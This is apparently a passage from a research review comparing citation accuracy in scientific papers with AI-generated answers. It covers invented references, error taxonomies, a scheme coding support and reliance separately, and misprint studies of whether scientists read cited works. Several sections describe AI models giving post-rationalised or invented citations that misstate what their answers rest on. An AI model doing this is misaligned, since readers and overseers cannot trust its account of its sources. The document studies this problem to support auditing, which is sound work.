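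Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from four archives. Some real references fail to match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the share of unmatched references before language models became common as a baseline and treated any later excess as invented. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law research. They estimate that 146,932 invented references entered the four archives in 2025.

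According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. This is much lower than the estimate by Zhao and colleagues for PubMed Central, which is about one in 370. Part of the gap is due to timing, because the audit averages over three years in which the problem grew quickly. The audit's figure is also best read as a minimum because, according to Practical Neurology, the audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, which an invented reference may well lack, and its validation did not estimate how many fakes it missed. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could be too high, because their method would also count references that went unmatched for any other new reason.

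The *Lancet* audit found that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). AI research has the same problem. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references that the company GPTZero found in 53 of 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences over two years, half of them at the most recent conference.

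Invented references are far less common in published papers than in the output of models on their own. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which 19.9% to 91.4% of the references that models generated were invented. Authors find most of their references without models, and they presumably remove some of the fakes. Later checks catch few of the rest. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their journal versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

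### Comparing AI rates with the human rate

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) counted 300 evaluation metrics in 134 papers on text generation with evidence, which helps explain why published rates are rarely measured the same way. The table lists the main AI results alongside the medical estimate.

| Study | Unit | Failure rate | Is a missing citation a failure? | Judge |
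|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baethge and Jergas, medical articles | Quotation | 16.9% | No | Researchers |
| Hirsch and colleagues, AI-Q precision | Citation | 12.4% | No | Language model |
| Hirsch and colleagues, AI-Q recall | Sentence that needs a citation | 35.5% | Yes | Language model |
| Onweller and colleagues, proprietary models | Statement and source pair | 23% to 61% | No | Language model |
| Webb, Google summaries | Claim | 33% | Only if no cited passage supports the claim | Specialised model |
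| EBU, news assistants | Whole answer | 31% | Yes, if the answer has no sources | Journalists |

AI-Q's precision is the closest match to the human figure in unit and in how it treats missing citations. Its failure rate of 12.4% is lower than the human 16.9%, but the standard error of three points gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 18%, which includes the human figure. The judge was also a language model, and the 22-point bias in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* is several times larger than the difference between the two rates.

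The standard for support matters as much as the judge. The medical figure includes minor errors, which do not invalidate the claim. Major errors alone come to 8.0%. An automated judge that returns only "pass" or "fail" may count a minor error as either. In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, changing the threshold raised the human error rate from 8.1% to 37.6% for the same citations, and most of the AI rates in the table fall within that range.

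The claims also differ in difficulty. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) gave models about 20 documents per question and knew in advance which ones contained the evidence, so they needed no judge. When GPT-5.2 answered correctly, it always cited the right document if a single one stated the answer, but it cited only 87% of the necessary documents if it had to combine facts from two to four. An agent that compares ten companies has to combine facts from several documents in almost every paragraph. Medical authors make many routine background statements that need only one source, although they also summarise whole bodies of research in a sentence.

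A fair comparison would therefore need more than the same field, raters and rules. The human and AI texts should also be of the same kind and make similar claims, and the raters should check both against the full sources without knowing who wrote which. They would report missing citations separately. The sample would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true error rates of 12% and 17% at the usual 5% significance level, the raters would need about

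$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.12 \times 0.88 + 0.17 \times 0.83)}{(0.17-0.12)^2} \approx 770$$

citations from each group, and more if errors cluster within articles.

### Studies that judged human and AI citations together

Patel and colleagues came fairly close to such a comparison. They had AI systems write related-work sections for 63 recent papers and compared them with the original human-written sections. The human sections scored 90% for precision, against 40% for OpenAI's deep-research product and 94% for the best system, which Patel and colleagues had built. But the human score comes from a small manual check, while a language model scored the AI sections. Patel and colleagues did not use the automated score for the human sections because the model had only the titles and abstracts of the sources cited there, whereas for the AI sections it had the exact passages the systems had used.

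In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) used their AI system, WikiCrow, to write articles about 240 human genes that already had substantial Wikipedia articles. The same experts then graded statements from both sets, 375 in total, without knowing which set each came from. Among statements with a citation, the source failed to support 13.9% of WikiCrow's and 28.8% of Wikipedia's. WikiCrow also left fewer statements uncited (3.5% against 13.6%).

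This is good evidence that a system from 2024 could cite more accurately than Wikipedia's editors on one narrow subject. It doesn't show that the system cited more accurately than scientists do in journals, and the team that built WikiCrow also ran the test. The result also shows why it matters that the same raters judged both texts. WikiCrow's failure rate of 13.9% is only slightly below the medical average of 16.9%, but the experts who produced WikiCrow's figure found twice as many failures in the human-written text.

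*Citing Less Critically* (2026) offers a way to compare human and AI citations on more closely matched claims. GPT-5.1 wrote replacements for sentences in which scientists cite other work, each for the same place in the article. Three annotators labelled the purpose of the citation in both versions, and all three found that GPT-5.1 expressed agreement with the cited work more often and disagreement less often. They did not see the cited papers or label the citations for accuracy. If annotators also read the sources, the same pairs of sentences could be used to compare how well the citations support the claims.

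## Types of citation error in papers and AI answers

Published citation error rates combine several kinds of mistake, which researchers have classified first for scientific papers and later for AI answers. A reader can find many of these types by comparing a statement with its source. Others show up only across many papers, and detecting one type requires evidence about how the author or model produced the statement.

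### Major, minor and secondary errors

Most medical researchers divide quotation errors into major ones, like De Lacey and colleagues' example about Korsakoff's syndrome, and minor ones, like the 42 abscesses that became "42 patients". Mogull describes three ways to make a major error. The source may not contain the claim. Authors writing about the papillary muscles of the heart, for instance, credited a classification of those in the left ventricle to an article that deals with the right ventricle and has no such classification. The source may be about something else, like an article on treating oesophageal cancer that authors cited as evidence that alcohol increases the risk of the disease. Or the source may contradict the claim. One team wrote that the average blood lead levels in its human subjects were below those usually associated with kidney failure, but cited a study of lead poisoning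 in rats in which kidney failure had persisted after blood lead returned to normal.

Minor errors include small numerical slips, oversimplifications and generalisations that keep the source's basic meaning. Mogull's example of a generalisation is an article that reported no association between serum retinol (vitamin A in the blood) and later cancer, when the source had reported this only for breast cancer. Calling this minor seems generous, because a reader would be misled about every other cancer. The boundary between minor and major errors depends heavily on what the rater thinks the statement is for.

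Many researchers also count secondary citations as errors, for example when a paper cites a review article for another team's result. Baethge and Jergas give three reasons: readers don't find the original evidence in the cited work, the review's authors get credit that belongs to the people who produced the data, and secondary citations themselves have high error rates. Other researchers call them "empty citations" or "lazy author syndrome".

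Researchers disagree about how to classify secondary citations. Of the 15 studies in Mogull's main analysis, four counted them as quotation errors, four reported them separately and seven didn't report them. Mogull separates "source errors" from "content errors" because a review, though a secondary source, can repeat a finding accurately. Separating them is better because a single citation can have both errors. Baethge and Jergas found five studies that counted multiple errors in the same quotation, with an average of 1.15 errors per wrong quotation.

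Wakeling and colleagues describe a finer scheme by Pavlovic and colleagues with seven types of error, including misinterpreted findings, incorrectly cited methods, non-existent results and citations in the wrong context. Wakeling and colleagues also surveyed authors, some of whom gave examples of how their own work had been miscited. One had described a strong correlation that the citing article presented as causation. Another had shown that macrophages (a type of immune cell) clear debris only "in young settings", but the citing article omitted this limit.

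### Grades of substantiation

Smith and Cumberledge graded each statement as fully, partially or not substantiated instead of classifying errors by type. In their dataset, *Selected Citations from Nature, Science, Nature Communications* (2020), they also recorded whether each citation was one of several given together.

Zhang and Abernethy (2024), in *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models*, wrote out definitions for these grades:

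- **Fully substantiated:** the source backs the relevant part of the statement.
- **Partially substantiated:** the statement contains a minor error that doesn't defeat its purpose.
- **Unsubstantiated:** the source backs no part of the statement, because it contradicts it, is unrelated to it or doesn't contain it.

These definitions don't cover a sentence that makes two claims when the source confirms one and doesn't mention the other. "Partially substantiated" doesn't fit because the sentence may contain no error, and "unsubstantiated" doesn't fit because the source supports part of it. Raters need to know whether "partially" means that the statement is slightly inaccurate or that the source covers only some of it.

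A source needs to support only the relevant part of a sentence, which is the part its citation is meant to cover. One statement in Zhang and Abernethy's dataset gave data for several places and cited a source only for the data from South China. GPT-4 Turbo, which they were testing as an error detector, graded the statement as partially substantiated because the source didn't cover Greenland and Svalbard, even though the citation wasn't meant to support the data from those places.

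### Distortions across many papers

A set of articles can mislead even when most of the individual citations are accurate. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied this by collecting all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the claim that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, is abnormally present in the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Greenberg then mapped the 675 citations between these papers that concerned the claim.

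Ten of the papers contained the most important data. Four of these, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and the other six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten. Greenberg calls this citation bias, meaning that authors systematically ignore papers that conflict with a claim.

An uneven count alone doesn't prove bias, since authors might have found the supportive papers more convincing or never heard of the others. But two of the six critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so its members must have known about those results. They still left one of the two uncited in their later work on β amyloid, although they made 104 citations to other papers with data on the subject.

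Greenberg's second distortion is amplification, in which a claim gains support through citations to papers that contain no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, and supportive citation paths, which are chains of papers each citing the next, grew 777-fold to 220,553. Four review papers by one research group lay on 95% of all paths.

The 777-fold figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because paths multiply. If ten papers cite a review that cites four studies, there are only 14 citations but 40 paths from the ten papers to the studies. Still, there is a stark contrast with the critical side, which has 21 citations and 28 paths.

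Greenberg groups the remaining distortions under "invention":

- **Citation diversion** changes the meaning of a source. Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found no β amyloid or its precursor protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.
- **Citation transmutation** turns a hypothesis into a fact. One paper stated that β amyloid deposits appear before other damage, citing a paper which had said only that they "may represent early changes".
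- **Dead end citation** points to a paper that doesn't address the claim. Of 37 citations for the idea that β amyloid appears early, nine were dead ends.
- **Back door invention** repeatedly presents conference abstracts as full, peer-reviewed papers.
- **Title invention** reports a result in a paper's title when the paper contains no such experiment.

Citation bias and amplification can only be seen by comparing many papers, but most forms of invention can be found by comparing one paper with a source it cites. Several of these forms are different names for major errors. For example, a dead end citation is the same mistake as the one about Korsakoff's syndrome.

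*Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies* borrows Greenberg's term "amplification" loosely, using it as another name for secondary citation. The two are related, but a secondary citation is one author's choice, while amplification is the combined effect of many such choices. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies the network method to claims about irrigation's share of the world's food and water. It follows each chain of citations to its end, looking for documents that don't make the claim or that make it without a source.

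### Types of error in AI answers

Researchers who classify AI citations often start with whether the source exists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* labels the legal norms that models cite as correct, wrong (a real norm that doesn't support the claim) or non-existent. In its 2026 results for 15 models, wrong norms outnumbered non-existent ones by about 28 to one, so checking only whether each norm exists would have missed nearly all the errors.

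It can also be hard to tell whether a cited work exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes how Ansari sorted the 100 invented references that GPTZero found in NeurIPS papers into five types. About two thirds were total fabrications, but another 27% had only some of their details corrupted, and an auditor has to decide whether such a reference still identifies a real work. *GhostCite* (2026) argues that fabrication by language models is fundamentally different from human carelessness, though it also mentions that early studies found human references to sources that didn't exist. The cause matters for preventing the problem, but an auditor who has only the reference usually can't determine it.

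Legal citations can fail in more places because they are more precise. An American lawyer gives the name of a case, the volume and page where it begins, and often a "pincite" to the page that contains the point. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) builds a taxonomy from court cases about hallucinated citations. Its types include a case name paired with the location of a different real case, and a correct case with the wrong pincite. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes a test using citations corrupted at three levels of difficulty. It is easy to detect a swapped case, but harder to detect a citation to a part of the right case that doesn't support the proposition.

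Wallat and colleagues take a broader view and list four things a good citation should be:

- **Correct:** it accurately represents what the cited document contains.
- **Appropriate:** it is relevant and meaningful.
- **Comprehensive:** the citations cover all the key points in the answer.
- **Faithful:** it reflects the process that actually led to the answer.

They illustrate two of these errors with a question about how long Gabby is in a coma in the novel *The Choice*. The model answered "three months". It attached two citations to the word "novel" and three to the title, which was already in the question, but none to "three months". If all five citations are correct, the answer scores 100% for precision, but the reader can't use them to check the only fact requested.

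Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish response failure, in which no combination of the documents supports the model's answer, from citation failure, in which the documents support the answer but the model doesn't cite all the ones needed. In their example, someone asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. If the model answers "1960", that is a response failure. If it gives the right date but cites only one of the two documents, or replaces one with an irrelevant document, that is a citation failure. The two need different remedies, because better citation can't fix an answer that the documents don't support.

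Neither label indicates whether a statement is true. Wallat and colleagues point out that a model can copy a false statement from a document and cite that document correctly.

### How the types correspond

The table matches the error types from research on papers with their nearest equivalents in AI answers. Some matches are analogies. None of these AI taxonomies has a category for citation bias or amplification, but a system that retrieves documents and chooses which to cite could produce both.

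| Type in papers | Counterpart in AI answers | Can reading the cited source reveal it? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major error, including diversion and dead end citation | Wrong citation: a real source that doesn't support the statement | Yes | None |
| Minor error | Statement slightly less exact than its source | Yes | None |
| Secondary citation | Citing a web page, or the agent's own notes, that only repeats the fact | Usually | The original work |
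| Transmutation | Hypothesis stated as fact | Yes, for one citation | Earlier papers, to see how the claim changed |
| Back door or title invention | Treating an abstract or a title as a full result | Usually | The publication record |
| Untraceable reference | Invented reference | No, there is nothing to read | A search of databases and archives |
| Statement no outside source could substantiate | Statement about the system's own procedure | No | A record of what the authors or system did |
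| Missing citation | Answer that isn't comprehensive | No | The full answer and a search for relevant works |
| Unnecessary citation, such as a favour to a colleague | Inappropriate citation | Not by itself | The question and the purpose of the statement |
| Citation bias | Citing only the documents that agree | No | Other relevant documents, including any retrieved but not cited |
| Amplification | Several citations that all go back to one origin | Not from one source | The references behind each source |
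| No category | Supported citation that the model didn't rely on | No | Tests or records of how the model produced the statement |

### The missing category

The last row is empty on the human side because an accurate citation gets the best grade in a quotation study whether or not the author used the source. Greenberg's method also examines the links between papers, but it can't show what any author read before writing.

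The rules for secondary citations can reward the less faithful author. Suppose two authors learn of a finding from the same review article. One cites the review, and the other copies the review's reference to the original study without opening the study. If the study does contain the finding, raters will mark the first citation as a secondary error and the second as accurate, even though only the first author cited the source they used.

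Researchers who study quotation errors occasionally encounter claims about reliance, such as when authors say they followed another paper's methods. According to Times Higher Education, Smith and Cumberledge classed such statements as "impossible to substantiate" and counted them as errors of support.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and causally influenced it. "Unfaithful" can therefore mean that the source doesn't support the statement, that the model didn't rely on the source, or both, and an overseer would respond differently in each case.

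Papers also differ in how they use the term "post-rationalised". *Cited but Unused* (2026) applies it only to citations that are correct but not faithful, while Wallat and colleagues also apply it to wrong citations. In their example, a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears in it.

Researchers also disagree about what a model should cite when it can answer without a source. Buchmann and Gurevych want it to cite a supporting document anyway, so that the reader can verify the answer. Wallat and colleagues want it to cite itself or nothing, which helps someone who wants to understand the system. Both positions are reasonable, but the same citation can be a success under one and a failure under the other.

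### Coding support and reliance separately

A simple solution is to record support and reliance in separate fields. The coder makes one entry for each pair of statement and cited source, and first notes which part of the statement the citation is meant to cover. This avoids the mistake GPT-4 Turbo made with the data from South China.

| Field | Codes | What the coder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Full, partial, none, cannot be determined | The statement and the source |
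| Reliance | Yes, no, cannot be determined | Evidence of how the author or system produced the statement |

When support is partial, the coder notes whether the statement is inaccurate or the source incomplete. The same note can include the older labels, such as "secondary citation" or "contradicts the statement". The coder marks support as "cannot be determined" when the source is behind a paywall, or when a sentence ends in a string of references and nobody can tell what each one is for. This code also suits the methods statements that Smith and Cumberledge counted as errors. If a search shows that the source doesn't exist, the coder enters "none" or "no" in both fields and notes that the reference is invented.

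Coders should start by marking reliance as "cannot be determined", because agreement between two texts rarely shows that one came from the other. They can change it to "no" if the system wrote the answer before it searched for sources. Otherwise they need a test, such as changing a fact in the source and seeing whether the answer changes to match. They should record which test they used.

*Cited but Unused* drops undetermined cases, where its test gives an unclear result. This is sensible for collecting clearly labelled examples, but it can distort a rate. Suppose that out of 100 citations, the model relied on the source for 60 and didn't for 10, and the other 30 are undetermined. Dropping the 30 gives a reliance rate of 86%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

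Here are three citations coded with the scheme. The first is from De Lacey and colleagues. The other two use the Berlin and Kinshasa examples, with imagined test results.

| Citation | Support | Reliance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, citing a source that never mentions it | None | Cannot be determined | The source's text |
| "Berlin", citing a passage that names Berlin as the capital of Germany | Full | No | The passage is changed to say "Bonn", and the model still answers "Berlin" |
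| "28 March 2004", citing the report of a coup in Kinshasa | Partial (incomplete) | Yes | The date in the report is changed, and the model gives the new date |

In the Korsakoff case, we can't tell from the published article whether to code reliance as "no". The cited source never mentions the syndrome, which is evidence against reliance, but the authors may have read a general statement about memory there and wrongly applied it to these patients.

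The Berlin citation would pass every check in a quotation study. The "no" does not show whether the model used the original passage, but it is still the useful code for an overseer who wants to know whether correcting a document will correct the answer.

The Kinshasa report supports the date but doesn't say that Kinshasa is the capital, so its support is incomplete even though the model relied on it. If the model also relied on but didn't cite the document that names the capital, that document has no entry, because the scheme covers only cited sources. An auditor who wants to find uncited influences has to test the other documents too.

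## Whether scientists relied on the works they cite

Quotation checks can't show whether an author used a source, so researchers have looked for other evidence. Some have traced misprints across reference lists, assuming that an author who repeats a misprint copied the reference from someone else's list. Others have asked authors how much the works they cited had influenced them. The best-known results are that authors copy 70% to 90% of their citations, and that more than half of cited works had little influence on the papers that cite them. Neither figure measures reliance on a source for a particular statement, so neither is a suitable human baseline for unfaithful citations by AI.

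### Repeated misprints

Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, studied citations to twelve famous physics papers in the ISI citation database. They looked for errors in the volume, page number and year, and treated two misprints as the same only if every digit matched.

The fifth paper on their list, published by Kosterlitz and Thouless in 1973, had 4,301 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but only 45 different misprints appeared, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. So many authors are very unlikely to have made the same mistake independently.

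Let $T$ be the total number of misprinted citations and $D$ the number of distinct misprints. The first author to make each misprint shows no sign of having copied, while the other $T-D$ repeated an existing error. If the first group all went to the original paper, the share of citers who did so is

$$R \approx \frac{D}{T} = \frac{45}{196} \approx 0.23$$

That assumption is too generous, because someone can copy a reference from a list and mistype it. Simkin and Roychowdhury later show in *Theory of citing* (2011) that the formula holds without it. On average, other authors repeated each of the 45 misprints $(196-45)/45 \approx 3.4$ times. People presumably copy correct references as readily as misprinted ones, so each reference taken from the original also leads to about 3.4 copies. About one in every 4.4 citations is therefore taken from the original, which again gives 0.23.

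The formula needs a small correction, because authors who copy a reference sometimes add a new error. Suppose each new citer takes the reference from the original with probability $R$, and otherwise copies it from a paper that already cites it. In both cases the citer makes a new misprint with probability $M$. A new citation is then wrong if its author makes a slip or accurately copies an existing misprint. Once the share of wrong citations among all $N$ citations has settled,

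$$\frac{T}{N} = M + (1-R)(1-M)\frac{T}{N}$$

Each new slip adds one distinct misprint, so $M = D/N$. Solving for $R$ gives

$$R = \frac{D}{T}\cdot\frac{N-T}{N-D} = \frac{45}{196}\cdot\frac{4105}{4256} \approx 0.22$$

In practice $D/T$ takes a long time to settle, because recent misprints have had little time to spread. Even if no citer had consulted the original, the model would predict a $D/T$ of about 0.13 for a paper with this many citations and distinct misprints, so the formula overestimates $R$ when $R$ is low.

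To deal with this, Simkin and Roychowdhury simulated the process with values of $R$ from 0 to 0.9 and checked how often each value reproduced the observed number of misprints. The median estimate was 15% for the fifth paper and ranged from 10% to 49% across the twelve. When they pooled the papers and assumed a single value of $R$, the median was 18%, with a 95% probability that $R$ is below 34%. They concluded that authors copy about 70% to 90% of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

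The general conclusion goes further than the data. $R$ applies only to people who found the paper through someone else's reference list. Others find it directly, which matters little for a famous paper but a lot for an obscure one. By the same model, about four in ten citers of a paper with ten citations consulted it. For the journal *Physical Review D*, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate that 33% of citers consulted the paper they cited. That means about two thirds copied the citation, which is slightly below the range they give.

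### Objections to the misprint estimate

An author can copy a reference and still have read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated in their first report, *Read before you cite!*, that only about 20% of citers read the original. They argued that before the internet, an author with the paper at hand had little reason to copy the reference from elsewhere, and that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the error. They later conceded that nobody can rigorously prove that people who copy references haven't read the papers.

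Their definition of a reader also includes anyone who took the reference from a trusted source, such as a well-kept database. It counts an author who looked up the page number without opening the paper, but leaves out one who studied the paper as a student and later copied the reference from a colleague's article. $R$ therefore measures where authors got the bibliographic details, and the share who read the paper could be higher or lower.

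Critics also pointed out that some misprints are more likely than others, so different authors might make the same one by chance. About two thirds of the distinct misprints involved one wrong digit, one missing or extra digit, or two swapped digits. There are more than fifty ways to make such a mistake in a typical reference. If each accounted for one misprint in fifty, the most common misprint for the fifth paper should have appeared about four times, not 78. Chance alone could explain the 78 only if authors who made a mistake made that particular one 40% of the time. This convincingly answers the critics for the most common misprint, though some of the rarer repeats could still be coincidences.

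The counts also include misprints that authors repeated from their own earlier papers, which don't show that they copied from anyone else. Other misprints were database errors. Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 supposed misprints against the citing articles and found that 16 of the references were correct there. The table shows how such problems could change the simple estimate for the fifth paper. The last two rows assume that database errors made up the same share of its misprints, or about 36 of them.

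| Treatment of the fifth paper's misprints | $D$ | $T$ | $D/T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As counted | 45 | 196 | 0.23 |
| Repeats by papers with a shared author count once | 45 | 157 | 0.29 |
| Authors who repeat their own misprint count as readers | 56 | 196 | 0.29 |
| 36 database errors, all among the repeats | 45 | 160 | 0.28 |
| 36 database errors, all distinct | 9 | 160 | 0.06 |

None of these adjustments makes copying rare. The database may also have silently corrected some real misprints, and nobody knows how many. According to the US Office of Research Integrity's newsletter (ORI, 2003), a physicist who had studied citation statistics thought the 20% figure was too low and suggested 50%, but the newsletter doesn't give the basis for this number. Copying was probably very common among people who cited these twelve papers, but the share who copied is uncertain, and the share who hadn't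 read the papers is even more uncertain.

### Errors in titles, quotations and claims

Researchers have also traced errors that two authors are less likely to make independently than a wrong digit. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a 1983 study by Broadus, who examined 148 papers that cited both a renowned book and an article whose title the book had misquoted. Of these, 34 (23%) repeated the book's mistake. That share is lower than Simkin and Roychowdhury's own estimate, but it would miss authors who copied the reference from another source that had the title right.

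An error in a quotation is better evidence of where an author got the content. Hoerman and Nowicke studied a passage by the philosopher Ortega that two sociologists had quoted with three distortions. Of the seven papers they found that cited the sociologists and also quoted Ortega, six repeated all three distortions. The wording in those six almost certainly came from the sociologists' version, but seven papers are far too few to estimate how often this happens in general.

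Authors can also misreport a work's whole argument, which suggests they hadn't read it. Wakeling and colleagues describe a study in which Stang and colleagues examined citations to a commentary on the Newcastle-Ottawa scale, a tool for judging the quality of observational studies. The commentary opposed using the scale in systematic reviews, but 98% of indirect quotations presented it as supporting that use. Stang and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of the reviewers who cited the commentary hadn't read it. This inference seems reasonable, although careless readers could have made the same mistake.

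*The mystery of the phantom reference* (2020), a forum post, quotes the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing on an article made up to illustrate a publisher's reference format. Nearly 400 articles in the Web of Science database cited the invented article, which nobody can have read. Some authors may have forgotten to delete the example from a template, so the case can't show how often people knowingly cite unread work.

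Chen and colleagues looked for signs of indirect reading on a much larger scale. They compared about 50,000 pairs of papers, matched on field and year, that cited the same claim from the same original. One paper in each pair also cited an intermediary, a third paper that had cited the original. The papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower for fidelity to the original, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the intermediary had reported the claim less faithfully, later papers tended to do so too.

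This pattern fits a "telephone effect", in which authors pick up each other's distortions. But the difference is small, and citing an intermediary doesn't prove that an author relied on it. Some claims may also be harder to summarise than others, which would lower the scores of both the intermediary and the later paper even if their authors had read the original carefully.

### What authors admit about their reading

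Klitzing, Hoekstra and Strijbos (2019), in *Literature practices*, surveyed 112 first authors of articles in five psychology and education journals. Of those who answered the question, 76.9% had cited at least one source they had not read in full. Thirty-two percent had cited secondary sources in their article. The response rate was 27%, and authors with worse habits may have been less willing to take part.

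In *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers*, roughly 20% of respondents admitted that, at least once in the previous three years, they had copied other people's citations to make it look as if they had consulted a source. In *The 'shades of grey' in research integrity*, citing papers without consulting the primary source was among the practices that 1,573 researchers in Portugal reported most often.

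These figures are shares of researchers, so they can't confirm or refute an estimate that authors copy most citations. A researcher who copied a citation once counts the same as one who does it in every paper. The Norwegian question was also about creating a false impression, while many people who copy a reference may only want to save typing.

### How much cited works influenced the research

For *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (2022), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues emailed 63,049 corresponding authors in 2018 and asked each about the influence of two references in a paper they had published in 2015. They received answers from 9,380 authors in 15 fields, covering 17,154 references.

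The main question was "How much did this reference influence the research choices in your paper?" The five possible answers came with explanations:

1. **Very minor:** the paper would have been very similar without the reference.
2. **Minor:** it influenced a small part, such as sentences added to the discussion.
3. **Moderate:** it influenced an important part, such as an additional analysis.
4. **Major:** it influenced a core part, such as the choice of theory or method.
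5. **Very major:** it motivated the whole project.

After excluding self-citations and an experimental group, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that 53.6% of references had minor or very minor influence and 17.6% had major or very major influence. The 53.6% figure may be slightly high for citations in general, because the researchers deliberately included many rarely cited papers. The predicted chance of major influence was 6.2% for a paper with one citation and 15.6% for one with 1,000.

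Authors also said they knew highly cited papers somewhat better. This makes the misprint results harder to interpret, since all the papers Simkin and Roychowdhury studied were famous. A physicist might know a famous paper well from lectures and colleagues but still copy its page number from another paper's reference list.

*Status drives how we cite* (2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that authors discovered 58.2% of the references before the project or during its early stages, such as design and data collection, and the rest later, during analysis, writing or peer review. References found while drafting the manuscript scored about one point lower on the five-point influence scale than references known before the project began. Authors also knew the contents of these later references less well and had found more of them through database searches. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest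 that researchers first look for ideas to pursue and later for references to justify the project and get it published.

People may misreport influence, for example because they are embarrassed to say that an obscure paper shaped their work. To test this, Teplitskiy and colleagues showed a random 15% of respondents how often other papers had cited each reference. If respondents were adjusting their answers to a paper's status, seeing these counts should have increased the adjustment. The supplementary information for *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* reports almost no effect. For less-cited papers, reported influence changed by −0.006 points, with a standard error of 0.056. The estimate for highly cited papers was also close to zero.

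The experiment is good evidence against a large bias from status, but it doesn't test the respondents' memory, and many were recalling decisions from at least three years earlier. It also can't detect a general tendency to exaggerate or play down the influence of other people's work, because that would affect both groups equally. An author may also not notice some influences, such as an idea absorbed from a paper and later thought of as common knowledge.

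### Good reasons to cite a work that had no influence

A citation can be proper even if its influence score is low. Wakeling and colleagues name three basic functions of citation: to give evidence for a statement, to credit earlier authors, and to place research in its scholarly context. A cited work can serve any of these functions without having changed what the citing authors did.

Giving credit is perhaps the clearest reason for scientists to cite a paper they did not rely on. Suppose a team finishes an experiment and learns during peer review that another group published the same result a year earlier. The earlier paper did not influence the experiment, but leaving it out would be unfair to the other group and mislead readers about who made the discovery. Scientists may also cite a paper to criticise it, to explain how their own work differs, or to help newcomers find the background.

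Other reasons for citing are harder to defend. In the survey by Klitzing and colleagues, 53.9% of respondents said that journal editors had asked them to add a source, and everyone who was asked to add or remove sources made at least one of the requested changes. Some requests were probably useful, since editors and reviewers notice missing work. But 19% of respondents said they cited sources to show their expertise, and 16.7% gave pragmatic reasons, such as pleasing reviewers.

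### Late references and post-rationalisation

A reference that a scientist finds after writing a claim can resemble an AI's post-rationalised citation. Suppose an author has often heard colleagues say that a disease is becoming more common, writes this in a paper, and then searches a database for a source to cite. The source played no part in the claim. Like a model that post-rationalises, the author may stop at the first paper that supports the claim and never see the ones that don't.

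The survey can't show how often this happens, because it asked when in the project authors found a reference, not whether they had already written the sentence that cites it. An author might find a paper late in the project, while drafting, learn a new figure from it, and then write a sentence to report that figure.

Influence on a project also differs from reliance for a single statement. The survey's example of minor influence is a reference that led the authors to add sentences to their discussion. If those sentences report what the reference found, the authors relied on it for them, yet the reference is part of the 54%. Conversely, an article may cite the paper that inspired the entire project only for a fact the authors already knew.

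Scientists and AI systems also work under different rules. In their tests of post-rationalisation, Khan and Bhuyan told models to answer using only the numbered passages, to end every sentence with exactly one citation, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer. A model that answers from memory and then adds a citation has broken these instructions. Scientists have no comparable duty to cite only works that influenced them. Klitzing and colleagues say the American Psychological Association's guidelines presuppose that authors have read what they cite. But an author can read a paper carefully without being influenced by it.

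For these reasons, an auditor who finds that 50% of a model's citations are unfaithful can't excuse it by saying that scientists copy 80% of their citations, or that 54% of scientists' references had little influence. The 80% figure concerns where authors got bibliographic details, and the 54% figure concerns their research choices. A human baseline would require evidence, for each statement, of what authors would have written without the cited source, and none of these studies collected it.

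### Tracers and timing in AI audits

The methods are more useful than the percentages for checking AI citations. A tracer works because an author or model is unlikely to have got that detail anywhere else. Simkin and Roychowdhury had to rely on accidental misprints, and needed a mathematical model to estimate how many people had copied correct references, which leave no trace. An auditor of an AI system can plant a distinctive detail in a source and see whether it appears in the answer. The detail should be part of the content that the model might use, such as a date or a measurement, because repeating a wrong page number would show only where the model got the reference.

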